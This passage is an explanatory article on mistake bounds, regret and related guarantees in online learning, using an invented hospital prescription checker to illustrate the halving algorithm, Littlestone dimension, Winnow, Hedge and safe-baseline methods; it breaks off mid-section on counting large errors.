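# Bounding the total number of errors as a safety guarantee for learning systems

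## Learning one prediction at a time

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies algorithms that learn while in use. Such an algorithm, called the learner, makes a prediction or takes an action, finds out how it did, adjusts, and moves on to the next case. It has no separate training period, so every error it makes while learning is an error in use. Some learners provably never exceed a fixed total number of errors, however long they run. These limits are called mistake bounds. The standard account of them goes back to Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988), which credits essentially the same way of counting to work by Barzdin and Freivald in 1972.

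As a safety guarantee, a limit of ten errors ever is more appealing than a rate of one error in every thousand cases. Whether it is better depends on what counts as an error and on what the proof assumes.

### One round

*Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) describes learning that proceeds in rounds. In each round, the learner receives a question, gives an answer, and then receives the true answer. It incurs a loss, a number that measures how far its answer was from the true one, and updates before the next round.

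A hospital system that checks prescriptions could learn one prediction at a time. It receives each order with the patient's record and either flags the order as dangerous or lets it pass. A pharmacist then reviews the order and records whether it really was dangerous, and the system revises its rule accordingly. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker of roughly this kind for anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent blood clots. It combines 1,129 rules about drug interactions, 44 rules about the patient, and a statistical model trained on pharmacists' past interventions. Its developers froze it before the final tests, so it is not an online learner. But pharmacists at the hospital where it was developed review every medication order, which provides the sort of feedback an online learner needs.

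A much smaller, invented checker can illustrate the theory. Each order it checks may show any of ten warning signs, such as poor kidney function, an interacting drug or an unusually high dose. A rule is a set of these signs, and it flags every order that shows at least one sign in the set. Each sign is either in the rule or out of it, so there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 candidate rules. One of them is right, but the checker starts with no information about which. The set of candidates that a learner considers is called its hypothesis class.

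Suppose the first order shows poor kidney function and an interacting drug, and no other sign. The checker lets it pass, but the pharmacist finds it dangerous, so the checker has made a mistake. This rules out the 256 rules that ignore both signs, because they would also have passed the order, and leaves 768. If the pharmacist had found the order safe, only the 256 would have remained.

A mistake is a round in which the learner's output is wrong by the stated standard. For yes-or-no answers, the usual standard is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Other losses measure how far off an answer is. If the checker puts the chance of danger at 0.7 and the order turns out to be dangerous, the loss might be 0.3, the difference between 0.7 and 1.

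The choice of standard matters because the 0–1 loss gives a needless alert the same weight as a missed overdose. Jeong and colleagues tested their system on 1,880 orders at three hospitals. It raised 522 alerts, of which 120 required a pharmacist to intervene, and it missed no order that needed intervention. Under the 0–1 loss, the other 402 alerts are mistakes. A system that missed 402 dangerous orders and raised no false alarms would have the same score, but it would be far worse to have in a hospital. *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?* (Bone, 2026) cites an estimate that medication errors cause 712 deaths a year in England and contribute to 1,708 more.

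### When some rule is right, and when none is

Every theorem in the field must restrict the problem in some way, because otherwise no learner can limit its errors. Shalev-Shwartz gives a simple example in which an opponent asks the same question in every round, waits for the learner's answer, and declares the opposite answer to be true. Any learner is then wrong in every round.

Mistake bounds assume that a single rule in the hypothesis class gives the correct answer in every round. Theorists call such a setting realizable. This is a strong condition, which the invented checker meets by assumption.

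A real checker could fail to meet this condition in two ways. First, the correct rule may not be among the candidates. If two drugs are each harmless alone but dangerous together, no rule that reacts to single signs can capture this, so all 1,024 candidates are wrong. Second, the feedback may be false. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that pharmacists' recorded interventions can leave out errors that nobody noticed. If a learner discards every rule that contradicts a verdict, one false verdict is enough to eliminate the right rule permanently. Tiwari, Gray and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* by adding noise to the answers given to learners of logical rules. The learner that discarded hypotheses lost the right one in every run. A learner that instead lowered the weight of erring hypotheses stayed within its theoretical limit.

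In the non-realizable, or agnostic, setting, no hypothesis fits all the answers. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*, note that no finite bound on the number of mistakes exists there. For example, if even the best of the 1,024 rules misjudges an order every month, a learner that matches it will keep making mistakes for as long as it runs. Theorists therefore measure regret instead, which is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparator such as the best fixed rule.

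### Where the inputs come from

Realizability restricts the answers. It says nothing about which orders arrive, or in what sequence, and on this point there are two classic assumptions.

Statisticians usually assume that each input is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, as if someone had shuffled all the prescriptions the hospital will ever write and dealt them out one at a time. Under this assumption, a frozen system that errs on 1% of a large test sample will err on about 1% of later inputs.

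The alternative is to let an adversary choose the inputs. The adversary knows how the learner works, sees its past answers, and picks whichever next input will do the most damage. Assuming an adversary is a way of stating that a theorem holds for every sequence of inputs, including the worst, so the adversary doesn't have to exist. Sometimes it does, as in Shalev-Shwartz's example of spam filtering, where spammers adapt to the filter.

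A deployed system cannot count on independent draws, as hospital data show. In the study by Jeong and colleagues, 1.1% of orders had prescribing errors in one hospital's records for 2020, 2.6% on two days at the same hospital in 2024, and 8.5% over five days at a second hospital. A third hospital reached 12.9% in one period, but that figure rests on 31 orders. Part of the spread probably reflects how closely pharmacists review orders, in which case the feedback varies along with the inputs and the assumption of independent draws is even less realistic.

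The same thing happens over time within one institution. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. Nobody altered the models, but the performance of all four drifted from its pre-deployment level. One system estimates the risk that a patient will need intensive care within 24 hours. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when the estimated risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate, fell from 1.01 before deployment to 0.71 after the first six months. The drift was associated more with missing and late data than with changes in the patients.

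Four systems in one organization are a small sample, and *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology, treats such decay as a risk rather than a certainty. But the review also cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found decay in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, so it would be imprudent for a safety case to assume that a system will not decay.

A guarantee against an adversary holds however much the mix of orders changes, as long as the same rule stays correct. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes changes in the inputs from changes in the right answer. In its examples, a new laboratory instrument shifts the values that reach the system, while an updated treatment guideline changes how those values relate to outcomes. Once a new guideline makes a different rule correct, the setting is no longer realizable and the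 proof no longer applies.

Littlestone points out that we can't predict from a bound of this kind how early the mistakes will come, because it assumes nothing about the inputs. The hospital might send the checker the same familiar order for five years, and then a kind of order it has never seen. The checker could still make the mistakes that the bound allows.

Both assumptions are extremes, and Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, remark that arguably neither is reasonable in the real world. They study adversaries of intermediate strength. One of these, the smoothed adversary, picks the worst input it can find, but random noise then alters the choice. Even a tiny amount of this noise makes some problems learnable that no learner can solve against a full adversary. Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, study a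 more general setting in which the adversary chooses a distribution from a restricted family in each round, and they work out which families allow learning. These results are useful where the source of the inputs is partly understood, but for a checker that will be used with new drugs and on new wards, someone would still have to argue that the restriction holds.

### Four questions to ask of a guarantee

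A guarantee, in this field, is a theorem about a learner. To know what it is worth one has to ask what it bounds, over which environments, with what probability, and under which assumptions. (The environment is whatever supplies the inputs and the feedback.)

A guarantee could bound any of four quantities. The first is the number of mistakes, or how many orders the checker ever misjudges. The second is regret, which is how much the checker's loss exceeds that of a chosen comparator, such as the single rule that turns out best in hindsight. The third is cumulative loss, the sum of the checker's losses over all rounds, with no comparator's loss subtracted. The fourth is the time of the last mistake, after which the checker never errs again. This can be very late even when mistakes are few. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) observe in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* that a learner may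 be right for a million rounds and only then make its one mistake.

The halving algorithm, which gives the answer that most of the surviving rules give, makes at most ten mistakes with the 1,024 rules. The four questions have clear answers here. The theorem bounds the number of mistakes on every sequence of orders, including one chosen by an adversary. The bound holds with certainty because the algorithm is deterministic. The theorem assumes that one of the rules is right throughout and that the algorithm receives the true verdict after every answer.

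Shalev-Shwartz also presents a learner that does not need any rule to be right. It randomizes its answers, and its bound holds on average over that randomness, provided that the environment fixes the true answer without knowing the outcome of the random choice. But the bound covers only regret, so if all the rules are poor, the checker may misjudge orders forever without violating the guarantee.

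A probabilistic guarantee can rely on randomness in the learner or in its inputs. Designers control the learner's coin flips but not the inputs, so a guarantee that relies on random inputs is only as good as the assumed distribution. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, criticizes probabilistic guarantees in general because their assumptions about inputs may fail in practice and because they can miss rare events. Guarantees that hold with certainty also depend on assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and concludes that current methods cannot yet give strong assurances about the behavior of frontier AI systems.

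A good test record does not guarantee few errors in the future. The anticoagulant checker missed nothing that needed intervention in 1,880 orders, but each test lasted between one and five days, and Jeong and colleagues advise caution. The record can bound errors on next year's orders only if those orders resemble the ones tested.

The protocol assumes that feedback arrives in every round, which is easy to overlook because this assumption is not in the statement of the theorem. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system in which orders that satisfy the rules go directly to pricing and dispensing, and only the others receive further review. A learner in that position would receive feedback on its false alarms but might never receive any on the dangerous orders it let through. Feedback can also be late. In the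 systems that Kopanitsa followed, the true outcome took from a day to eight weeks to become known. A checker that handles hundreds of orders a day could repeat the same mistake many times before the first feedback arrived.

The standard model also assumes that a wrong answer adds to the learner's total loss and changes nothing else. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that the learner's actions in this model have no permanent effect on the environment, and that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. The checker receives the next order regardless of what happened to the last patient. This simplification is fair for most of the checker's errors, but it leaves out catastrophe, the error that no later good performance can make up for.

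## Bounds on the number of mistakes

A mistake bound covers the worst case over two unknowns at once: which rule is right, and which inputs arrive. To define it as Littlestone does, fix a learner A and a hypothesis class H, and suppose that some hypothesis h in H supplies the true answer in every round. The worst case is

M<sub>A</sub>(H) = sup<sub>h ∈ H</sub> sup<sub>x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …</sub> (number of rounds t in which A's answer to x<sub>t</sub> differs from h(x<sub>t</sub>)).

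The supremum, written sup, is the smallest number that no case exceeds. Any number at least as large as M<sub>A</sub>(H) is a mistake bound for A on H. The input sequences can have any length and order. The requirement that h belong to H is the realizability assumption.

Some learners have much lower mistake bounds than others on the same class. The hypothetical prescription checker has 1,024 candidate rules, each a set of warning signs. The simplest learner follows any one rule that has fitted every verdict so far. Each mistake eliminates at least the rule it was following, and the right rule is never eliminated, so it makes at most 1,023 mistakes.

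The checker can make that many mistakes. Suppose the right rule contains all ten signs. The hospital sends an order that shows all ten signs, then the ten orders with nine signs, then the 45 with eight, and so on down to the orders with one sign. Each time, the checker happens to follow the rule that contains exactly the signs the order lacks. That rule fits every earlier verdict but lets the new order pass, and the mistake eliminates only that rule.

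### The halving algorithm

The halving algorithm avoids this by consulting all the surviving rules. It works in three steps.

1. Keep a list of the rules that agree with every verdict so far. At the start, the list contains all N rules in the class.
2. When an order arrives, count the listed rules that would flag it and those that would let it pass, and give the answer of the larger group. In a tie, either answer will do.
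3. When the verdict arrives, delete every rule that would have got it wrong.

The proof of its bound is short. Whenever the algorithm errs, at least half of the listed rules were wrong and leave the list. After M mistakes, at most N/2<sup>M</sup> of the original N rules remain. The right rule never leaves the list, so 1 ≤ N/2<sup>M</sup>, and therefore M ≤ log<sub>2</sub> N. For 1,024 rules, the limit is ten mistakes. The proof does not use the number of rounds, so the limit holds however long the checker runs.

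Of the 1,024 rules, 768 would flag the order that shows poor kidney function and an interacting drug, so the algorithm flags it. If the pharmacist finds the order safe, the algorithm has made a mistake, but only 256 rules remain and it can make at most eight more. If the pharmacist finds it dangerous, the algorithm was right and 768 rules remain, which is less than 2<sup>10</sup>, so it can make at most nine mistakes. The hospital can thus recompute the maximum number of mistakes left after every verdict, and even a correct answer can lower it.

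Littlestone notes that the same proof works if the algorithm deletes rules only after mistakes. A pharmacist would then have to report every error to the checker but would not have to confirm its correct answers.

### Mistake trees

No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes on the checker's rules. An adversary can send ten orders, each showing a different single sign, and contradict the learner's prediction every time. Any ten verdicts on these orders fit exactly one of the 1,024 rules, so the adversary stays within the realizable setting.

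The same idea gives a lower bound on the number of mistakes for any class, but in general the adversary has to choose each question based on the previous answers. Suppose a different checker only has to learn a dose limit. Doses run from 1 to 7 units, and the rule with limit a flags every dose of a or more. The eight candidate rules range from limit 1, which flags every dose, to limit 8, which flags none. The adversary can plan its questions as a tree of doses, with a left branch for the verdict "safe" and a right branch for "dangerous" at each dose.

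```
                          dose 4
                  safe /          \ dangerous
                 dose 6            dose 2
                /      \          /      \
           dose 7    dose 5    dose 3    dose 1
            /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
limit:     8    7    6    5    4    3    2    1
```

The adversary first presents an order for 4 units. If the learner flags it, the adversary declares it safe, which leaves limits 5 to 8. The next order is for 6 units. If the learner allows it, the adversary declares it dangerous, which leaves limits 5 and 6. The adversary then asks about 5 units and contradicts the learner again. The learner has made three mistakes in three rounds, and one limit still fits all three verdicts.

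Littlestone calls this a mistake tree. It is complete if every path from top to bottom has the same length and the verdicts along each path fit some hypothesis in the class. The Littlestone dimension L(H) of a class H is the depth of its deepest complete mistake tree. The name seems to date from the 2009 paper by Ben-David and colleagues, according to *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020). An adversary with a complete tree of depth d can force any deterministic learner to make d mistakes by following a path down the tree, so no such learner can have a mistake bound below L(H).

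A complete tree of depth d has 2<sup>d</sup> paths, and no hypothesis fits two of them, so L(H) is at most log<sub>2</sub> N. It can be far smaller. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the example of rules that each flag a single point on the real line. There are infinitely many such rules, but the dimension is 1. A learner can let every point pass until its first mistake, which reveals the correct rule.

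### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

The number of remaining rules, which the halving algorithm relies on, is therefore only a rough guide to how many mistakes are still possible. Littlestone shows this with a class of nine rules on eight inputs. Five of the rules each flag only one input, a different one of the first five. The other four all flag the sixth input, and between them they give all four combinations of answers on the seventh and eighth.

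Suppose the sixth input arrives first. The halving algorithm lets it pass, because five rules would let it pass and only four would flag it. If the input is dangerous, those four rules remain, and the adversary can use the seventh and eighth inputs to force two more mistakes, for a total of three. Flagging the sixth input would have been better. If that answer had been wrong, the five single-input rules would have remained, and they allow only one more mistake.

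Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes this choice systematically. It keeps the same list as the halving algorithm, but predicts the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension, regardless of the groups' sizes. On the nine rules, it never makes more than two mistakes.

The algorithm never makes more than L(H) mistakes on any class H. Suppose the listed rules have dimension d when a new input arrives. If both groups had dimension d, joining their complete trees of depth d under the new input would give a complete tree of depth d + 1 for the whole list. No such tree exists, so at least one group has a dimension below d. The algorithm predicts with the group of higher dimension, so if it is wrong, the surviving group has dimension at most d − 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one. At dimension 0, all the surviving rules agree on every input, so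 the algorithm makes no more mistakes.

The adversary can always force L(H) mistakes and this algorithm never makes more, so L(H) is exactly the best mistake bound for the class. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* that most results of this kind in learning theory are correct only up to constant factors. They add that the exact equality holds only for deterministic learners in the realizable setting. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) base their argument in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* on how hard the dimension is to compute.

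Randomizing can reduce a learner's expected number of mistakes by at most half. Filmus and colleagues prove that the best expected number is half the average depth of a suitable tree, which is five for the checker's rules. A checker that tosses a fair coin for each of the ten single-sign orders makes five mistakes on average, but it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten wrong. A hospital that wants a limit no run can exceed still has to plan for ten mistakes.

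### Learners that must use an approved rule

Both algorithms combine the surviving rules, and the combination may not belong to the class. This is a drawback for an organization that wants to approve every rule before use, or to read the rule in force on a given day. *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning* (Chase and Mehalel, 2026) studies learners that must commit to a member of the class before they see the next input.

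The restriction can greatly increase the number of mistakes. Suppose again that each rule in the class flags a single point. Once a deterministic learner commits to a rule, the adversary can send the point that rule flags and declare it safe. With infinitely many points available, the learner errs in every round, although the dimension of the class is 1. But Chase and Mehalel prove that a learner that picks its rule at random can keep its expected number of mistakes over T rounds to at most a constant times L(H) log T. For some classes, no better bound is possible, so the expected number grows without limit as the system runs.

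Other classes avoid this problem, including that of the invented checker. The checker can start with the rule that contains all ten signs and, after each false alarm, drop every sign that the order showed. The rule it uses is always one of the 1,024 in the class. It never drops a sign that belongs to the right rule, so it never lets a dangerous order pass, and its only mistakes are false alarms. Each false alarm removes at least one sign, so the checker makes at most ten mistakes, the same limit as the halving algorithm has.

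### When most signs are irrelevant

With 1,000 possible warning signs, there would be 2<sup>1000</sup> rules, and the limit from halving would rise to 1,000 mistakes. If the right rule uses at most three of the signs, there are about 167 million candidates, and halving would make at most 27 mistakes. Littlestone also proves a lower limit, which here means that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 24. But halving would have to consult millions of rules for every order.

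The main result of Littlestone's paper is an algorithm called Winnow, which stores only one number per sign, a weight that starts at 1. Winnow flags an order if the weights of the signs present in it add up to more than a threshold, here 500. After a false alarm, it sets those weights to zero. After a missed dangerous order, it doubles them. If the right rule contains k of n signs, Winnow makes at most 2k log<sub>2</sub> n + 2 mistakes, which is 61 for three signs among 1,000. That is more than twice the bound for halving, but the computation is trivial, and Winnow doesn't need to be given k in advance. Irrelevant signs raise the bound only slightly, because it grows with the logarithm of n.

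### Threshold rules

The dose limits in the tree are threshold rules, which flag every value at or above a cut-off. Threshold rules are among the simplest rules possible, so they are a good test of what the Littlestone dimension measures.

With finitely many candidates, the dimension grows with the logarithm of their number. In *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, Daga and Ramu (2026) give a short proof that c thresholds have dimension log<sub>2</sub> c, rounded down, a result they credit to Maass and Turán. The surviving thresholds always form an unbroken run, and each input splits the run in two. The adversary can only be sure of keeping the shorter part, so its best choice is to split the run in the middle. It can force ten mistakes with 1,024 thresholds and 19 with a million. Doubling the precision of the scale adds one mistake.

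If the cut-off can be any whole number, no single limit on mistakes holds for all cut-offs. A learner can call every dose safe until it makes its first mistake, on a dangerous dose of y units. Only y cut-offs then remain, and binary search among them makes at most log<sub>2</sub> y more mistakes. The total is always finite, but it has no limit known beforehand because the adversary chooses y. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses this class to distinguish a guarantee of finitely many mistakes from a guarantee of at most some stated number. Only the second provides an error budget, though unequal prior weights can restore one for each cut-off separately.

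When the cut-off between safe and dangerous can be any real number, the learner can make infinitely many mistakes. Sutherland and Hu describe the adversary's strategy in lecture notes from 2025. In each round, the adversary sends the midpoint between the highest value so far declared safe and the lowest declared dangerous, then declares the opposite of what the learner predicted. Some cut-off always fits these verdicts, and there is always another midpoint, so the learner errs in every round forever.

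Yet these thresholds are easy to learn when the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. After n orders, the learner can err on the next one only if the new dose falls between the highest dose known to be safe and the lowest known to be dangerous. The new dose would then be one of the two, out of all n + 1, closest to the true limit from below and above. Each of the n + 1 doses is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of this is at most 2/(n + 1), or 0.2% after 999 orders. Adding up these chances gives fewer than 28 expected mistakes in the first million orders.

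Statistical learning theory measures difficulty by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. For thresholds it is 1, since no threshold flags a lower dose and passes a higher one. Littlestone proves that the VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, and he uses thresholds to show how much smaller it can be.

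Dose limits can still be learned in practice. Real scales have finite precision, and to force twenty mistakes on a continuous scale, an adversary would have to send doses that differ from the true limit by about a millionth of the range. But the example shows that a mistake bound can be very demanding, since a class may have no bound, or a large one, because of sequences that no hospital will produce.

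Daga and Ramu's experiments with intervals show that preparing for such sequences can lead to more mistakes under ordinary conditions. An interval rule has two cut-offs, like the target range for a drug's level in the blood. On a scale of 1,023 points, the optimal learner makes at most 18 mistakes. The natural learner, which waits for a first point inside the interval and then searches for both cut-offs, makes at most 19. But when Daga and Ramu drew the target at random and presented the points in random order, the natural learner averaged 6.8 mistakes and the optimal one averaged 9.0, about a third more.

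### What the number leaves open

A mistake bound does not assume a time limit or a distribution of inputs. If the checker handles a million orders and makes at most ten mistakes, its error rate is at most 0.001%, whatever the mix of patients.

A mistake bound counts every mistake equally, so two learners with the same bound can differ greatly in the harm they do. The halving algorithm and the cautious checker each make at most ten mistakes. If the halving algorithm lets orders pass when the count is tied, the ten single-sign orders can make it miss ten dangerous prescriptions, while the cautious checker never misses any.

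The mistakes may all come at the start. In Chase and Mehalel's statement of Littlestone's theorem, the best possible limit on mistakes over T rounds is the smaller of T and L(H). The checker could therefore misjudge each of its first ten orders. A short trial period gets no better guarantee than a long deployment, unless it has fewer rounds than the error budget.

The mistakes may also come very late. Suppose that only two candidate rules remain, and that they disagree on only one possible order, a particular combination of two drugs. The Littlestone dimension is 1, so the checker will make at most one more mistake. Suppose also that one of the two drugs comes onto the market only after ten years. At 300 orders a day, the checker will by then have answered more than a million orders without an error. Both rules give the same answers to all of those orders, so the checker will have learned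 nothing about which rule is right, and it may get the answer wrong when the combination is first ordered.

Kleinberg and colleagues construct a similar case for programs that generate text. Two languages have n sentences in common, and the generator can safely use these until they run out. At step n + 1 it must choose one language, and an adversary can make the other language the correct one.

The checker's mistake in the eleventh year is consistent with its guarantee, however serious the consequences for the patient. The hospital could not have predicted it from the checker's record, because a period without errors looks the same whether the last mistake has already happened or is still to come. If the combination never arrives, both rules stay on the list forever. Shalev-Shwartz's 2011 lecture notes state more generally that a learner with a mistake bound may never identify the right hypothesis,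 even after infinitely many examples.

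## Regret, cumulative loss and the number of large errors

Regret and cumulative loss remain useful measures when no candidate rule is right in every round. If the learner's cumulative loss after T rounds is L<sub>T</sub> and that of rule i is L<sub>i,T</sub>, the learner's regret against the best fixed rule is

R<sub>T</sub> = L<sub>T</sub> − min<sub>i</sub> L<sub>i,T</sub>.

Under the 0–1 loss, cumulative loss is the number of mistakes, and regret is the number of mistakes beyond the comparator's. The two are equal if the comparator never errs, as in the realizable setting. If the learner randomizes, both are usually expected values. Other losses track the number of mistakes less closely. Under absolute loss, for example, a checker that puts the chance of danger at 0.01 for each of 1,000 safe orders has a total loss of 10, the same as a checker that is completely wrong ten times and exactly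 right otherwise.

### Hedge

The standard learner for this setting is Hedge, also called the exponentially weighted forecaster. It works as follows for the hypothetical prescription checker with its 1,024 rules.

1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. When an order arrives, flag it with a probability equal to the share of the total weight that belongs to rules that would flag it.
3. When the verdict arrives, multiply the weight of every rule that was wrong by e<sup>−η</sup>, where η is a small positive number, the learning rate.

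Hedge never deletes a rule, so one false verdict from a pharmacist cannot eliminate the best one. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, give its regret bound for any sequence of losses between 0 and 1. With N rules and a constant learning rate, it is

R<sub>T</sub> ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The proof uses the total weight of the rules, which starts at N and never falls below the weight of the best rule, e<sup>−ηL*</sup>, where L* is that rule's cumulative loss. The logarithm of the total weight therefore falls by at most ln N + ηL*. By Hoeffding's lemma, it also falls in each round by at least η times the learner's expected loss in that round, minus η²/8. Summing over T rounds gives ηL<sub>T</sub> − η²T/8 ≤ ln N + ηL*, where L<sub>T</sub> is the learner's cumulative expected loss, and dividing by η gives the bound.

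The first term is large when the learning rate η is low, because Hedge reduces the weight of bad rules slowly, and the second is large when η is high, because single verdicts change the weights too much. Setting η = √(8 ln N/T) minimizes the sum of the two terms and gives a regret of at most √((T/2) ln N). *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this form of the bound from a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi.

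For 1,024 rules and a million orders, the limit is about 1,862 more mistakes than the best rule makes. The learning rate is about 0.0074, so a rule's weight drops to half of another's after it makes about 93 more mistakes.

With the same rules, the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes, but only if one rule is always right. Hedge does not need that assumption, but its limit of 1,862 covers only the mistakes it makes beyond those of the best rule. If the best rule misjudges 1% of the million orders, Hedge may make 11,862 mistakes on average. The limit on the excess also doubles whenever the number of orders quadruples, so it does not cap the total number of errors over an unlimited lifetime. As a share of all orders, the limit falls from 0.19% after a million orders to half that after four million.

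No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the order of √(T ln N) on every sequence. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove a better bound for losses that are independent draws from one distribution, provided that one rule beats all the others by at least Δ on average. A version of Hedge whose learning rate falls over time then has an expected regret against that rule of at most (4 ln N + 25)/Δ, however long it runs. If the best rule's error rate is one percentage point below that of its nearest rival, the bound is about 5,270. This is more than the worst-case limit for a million orders, but that limit grows with the number of orders. The expected total number of errors also includes the best rule's own mistakes, which the regret bound does not count.

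### Choosing the comparator

Regret compares a learner's mistakes with those of the best rule in its class, so a learner can have low regret and still make many mistakes. Suppose the best rule at hospital A misjudges 50,000 of a million orders, while the best rule at hospital B, which has a better set of candidates, misjudges 100. If A's learner matches its best rule, it has zero regret and makes 50,000 mistakes. If B's learner reaches the Hedge bound, it has a regret of 1,862 and makes 1,962 mistakes. B's learner is far safer despite its higher regret. A developer could also lower a learner's regret by deleting the best rules from the class.

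Regret is more useful for safety if it is measured against a baseline people already trust, such as the standard treatment for a disease. If the baseline is known to cause few errors, a learner with little regret against it must also cause few. Ordinary Hedge does not ensure this, because its regret against the baseline may grow like √T. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents COMPASS-Hedge, an algorithm whose expected regret against a chosen baseline grows only like (log T)². Apart from logarithmic factors, it also matches Hedge's best guarantees relative to the best fixed strategy, both when losses are independent and when they come from an adversary whose reactions to the learner are limited.

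COMPASS-Hedge builds on phased aggression, a method that Even-Dar and colleagues introduced in 2008. The learner gives weight 1 − α to the baseline strategy and α to Hedge. At first α is small enough that the learner can fall at most 1 behind the baseline, however badly Hedge does. If the baseline proves clearly worse than some other strategy, the learner is by then at least 1 ahead of the baseline, so α doubles and Hedge restarts. The learner can lose at most 2 to the baseline in the second phase, 4 in the third and 8 in the fourth, but it reaches the fourth phase only after gaining at least 1, 2 and 4 in the first three. It can therefore never be more than 8 − 7 = 1 behind overall.

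In the original method, the designer must set in advance how much regret Hedge may incur. Hu and colleagues let the algorithm estimate this amount and double the estimate when it proves too low. The repeated restarts account for the logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, (ln T)² is about 191, but the theorem leaves its constant factor unspecified.

Hu and colleagues tested COMPASS-Hedge on daily returns of S&P 500 shares from 2015 to 2024, with an index fund as the baseline. The algorithm stayed close to the fund throughout, while two versions of Hedge fell well behind.

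The guarantee limits an expected total, so earlier gains can offset later errors. Calling it a hard safety constraint, as they do, is therefore too strong. A checker that has raised 500 fewer needless alerts than the baseline could then miss 500 more dangerous orders and still have no regret under the 0–1 loss. A hospital could reduce this problem by choosing a loss that gives missed orders more weight. If a needless alert has a loss of 0.01 and a missed dangerous order has a loss of 1, avoiding 500 alerts offsets only five missed orders.

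Earlier work on safe baselines mostly has the same weakness. The learner in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares its total reward so far with the baseline's, and falls back on the baseline whenever a new choice might put its total too far behind. Hu and colleagues note that such methods usually guarantee only a fixed fraction of the baseline's return. With a 1% allowance, a learner handling a million orders could make up to 10,000 fewer correct decisions than the baseline. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies the constraint to each episode separately, so earlier good results cannot make up for a bad one now.

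### When the learner sees only the result of its own choice

COMPASS-Hedge requires the loss that each option would have produced in every round. An investor has this information, because stock markets publish the returns even on shares the investor didn't buy. The prescription checker also has it if a pharmacist reviews every order, because the pharmacist's verdict shows which of the 1,024 rules were right. But a doctor who chooses between two drugs sees only how the patient does on the drug prescribed. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

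Hu and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use models of the body to estimate how a patient would have responded to a different dose. These estimates may be good, but the theorem applies to true losses, so it does not cover errors in the models.

With bandit feedback, a learner that guarantees very low regret against a baseline action must accept much higher worst-case regret against another. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) proves that if a learner's worst-case regret against one of K actions is B over n rounds, its worst-case regret against some other action is at least of the order of nK/B. Suppose there are two drugs and a million patients. Leaving constant factors aside, a learner that treats the drugs equally can keep its regret against each to about 1,000. To reduce its regret against the established drug to 10, it must accept about 100,000 against the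 new one. If its regret against the established drug must stay below a constant, its regret against the new one grows in proportion to the number of patients.

The reason is that the learner can find out how well the new drug works only by prescribing it, and each trial may lead to a worse outcome. A fixed limit on total losses allows only so many trials, which may be too few to detect a small advantage. The learner then stays with the old drug forever, even if the new one is better.

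Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, showed how to avoid this result for baselines that choose at random. If the baseline takes every action with probability at least δ, the learner can keep its expected regret against the baseline to at most 1 and its regret against the best strategy to the order of √T/δ, up to logarithmic factors. The condition suits games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the safest strategy is to play each move with probability 1/3. It is hard to meet in medicine, because a trusted treatment protocol does not give every available drug to some patients at random. Müller and colleagues point out that the learner can restrict itself to the actions the baseline uses, but then it will never discover a better one outside that set.

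### Counting large errors

Regret also adds up losses of every size, which is a problem however good the comparator is. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) examines this problem in reinforcement learning, where a learner takes a series of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next.

In their setting, the learner works in episodes of H steps. An episode could be a course of treatment for one patient, with ten decisions to make. A policy specifies which action to take in each state at each step, and each action earns a reward between 0 and 1. The gap in episode k, written Δ<sub>k</sub>, is the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the policy the learner used. With ten steps, it lies between 0 and 10. Regret after T episodes is the sum of the gaps:

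R(T) = Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + Δ<sub>T</sub>.

Dann and colleagues also count the episodes whose gap exceeds a threshold ε, over an unlimited number of episodes:

N<sub>ε</sub> = number of episodes k with Δ<sub>k</sub> > ε.

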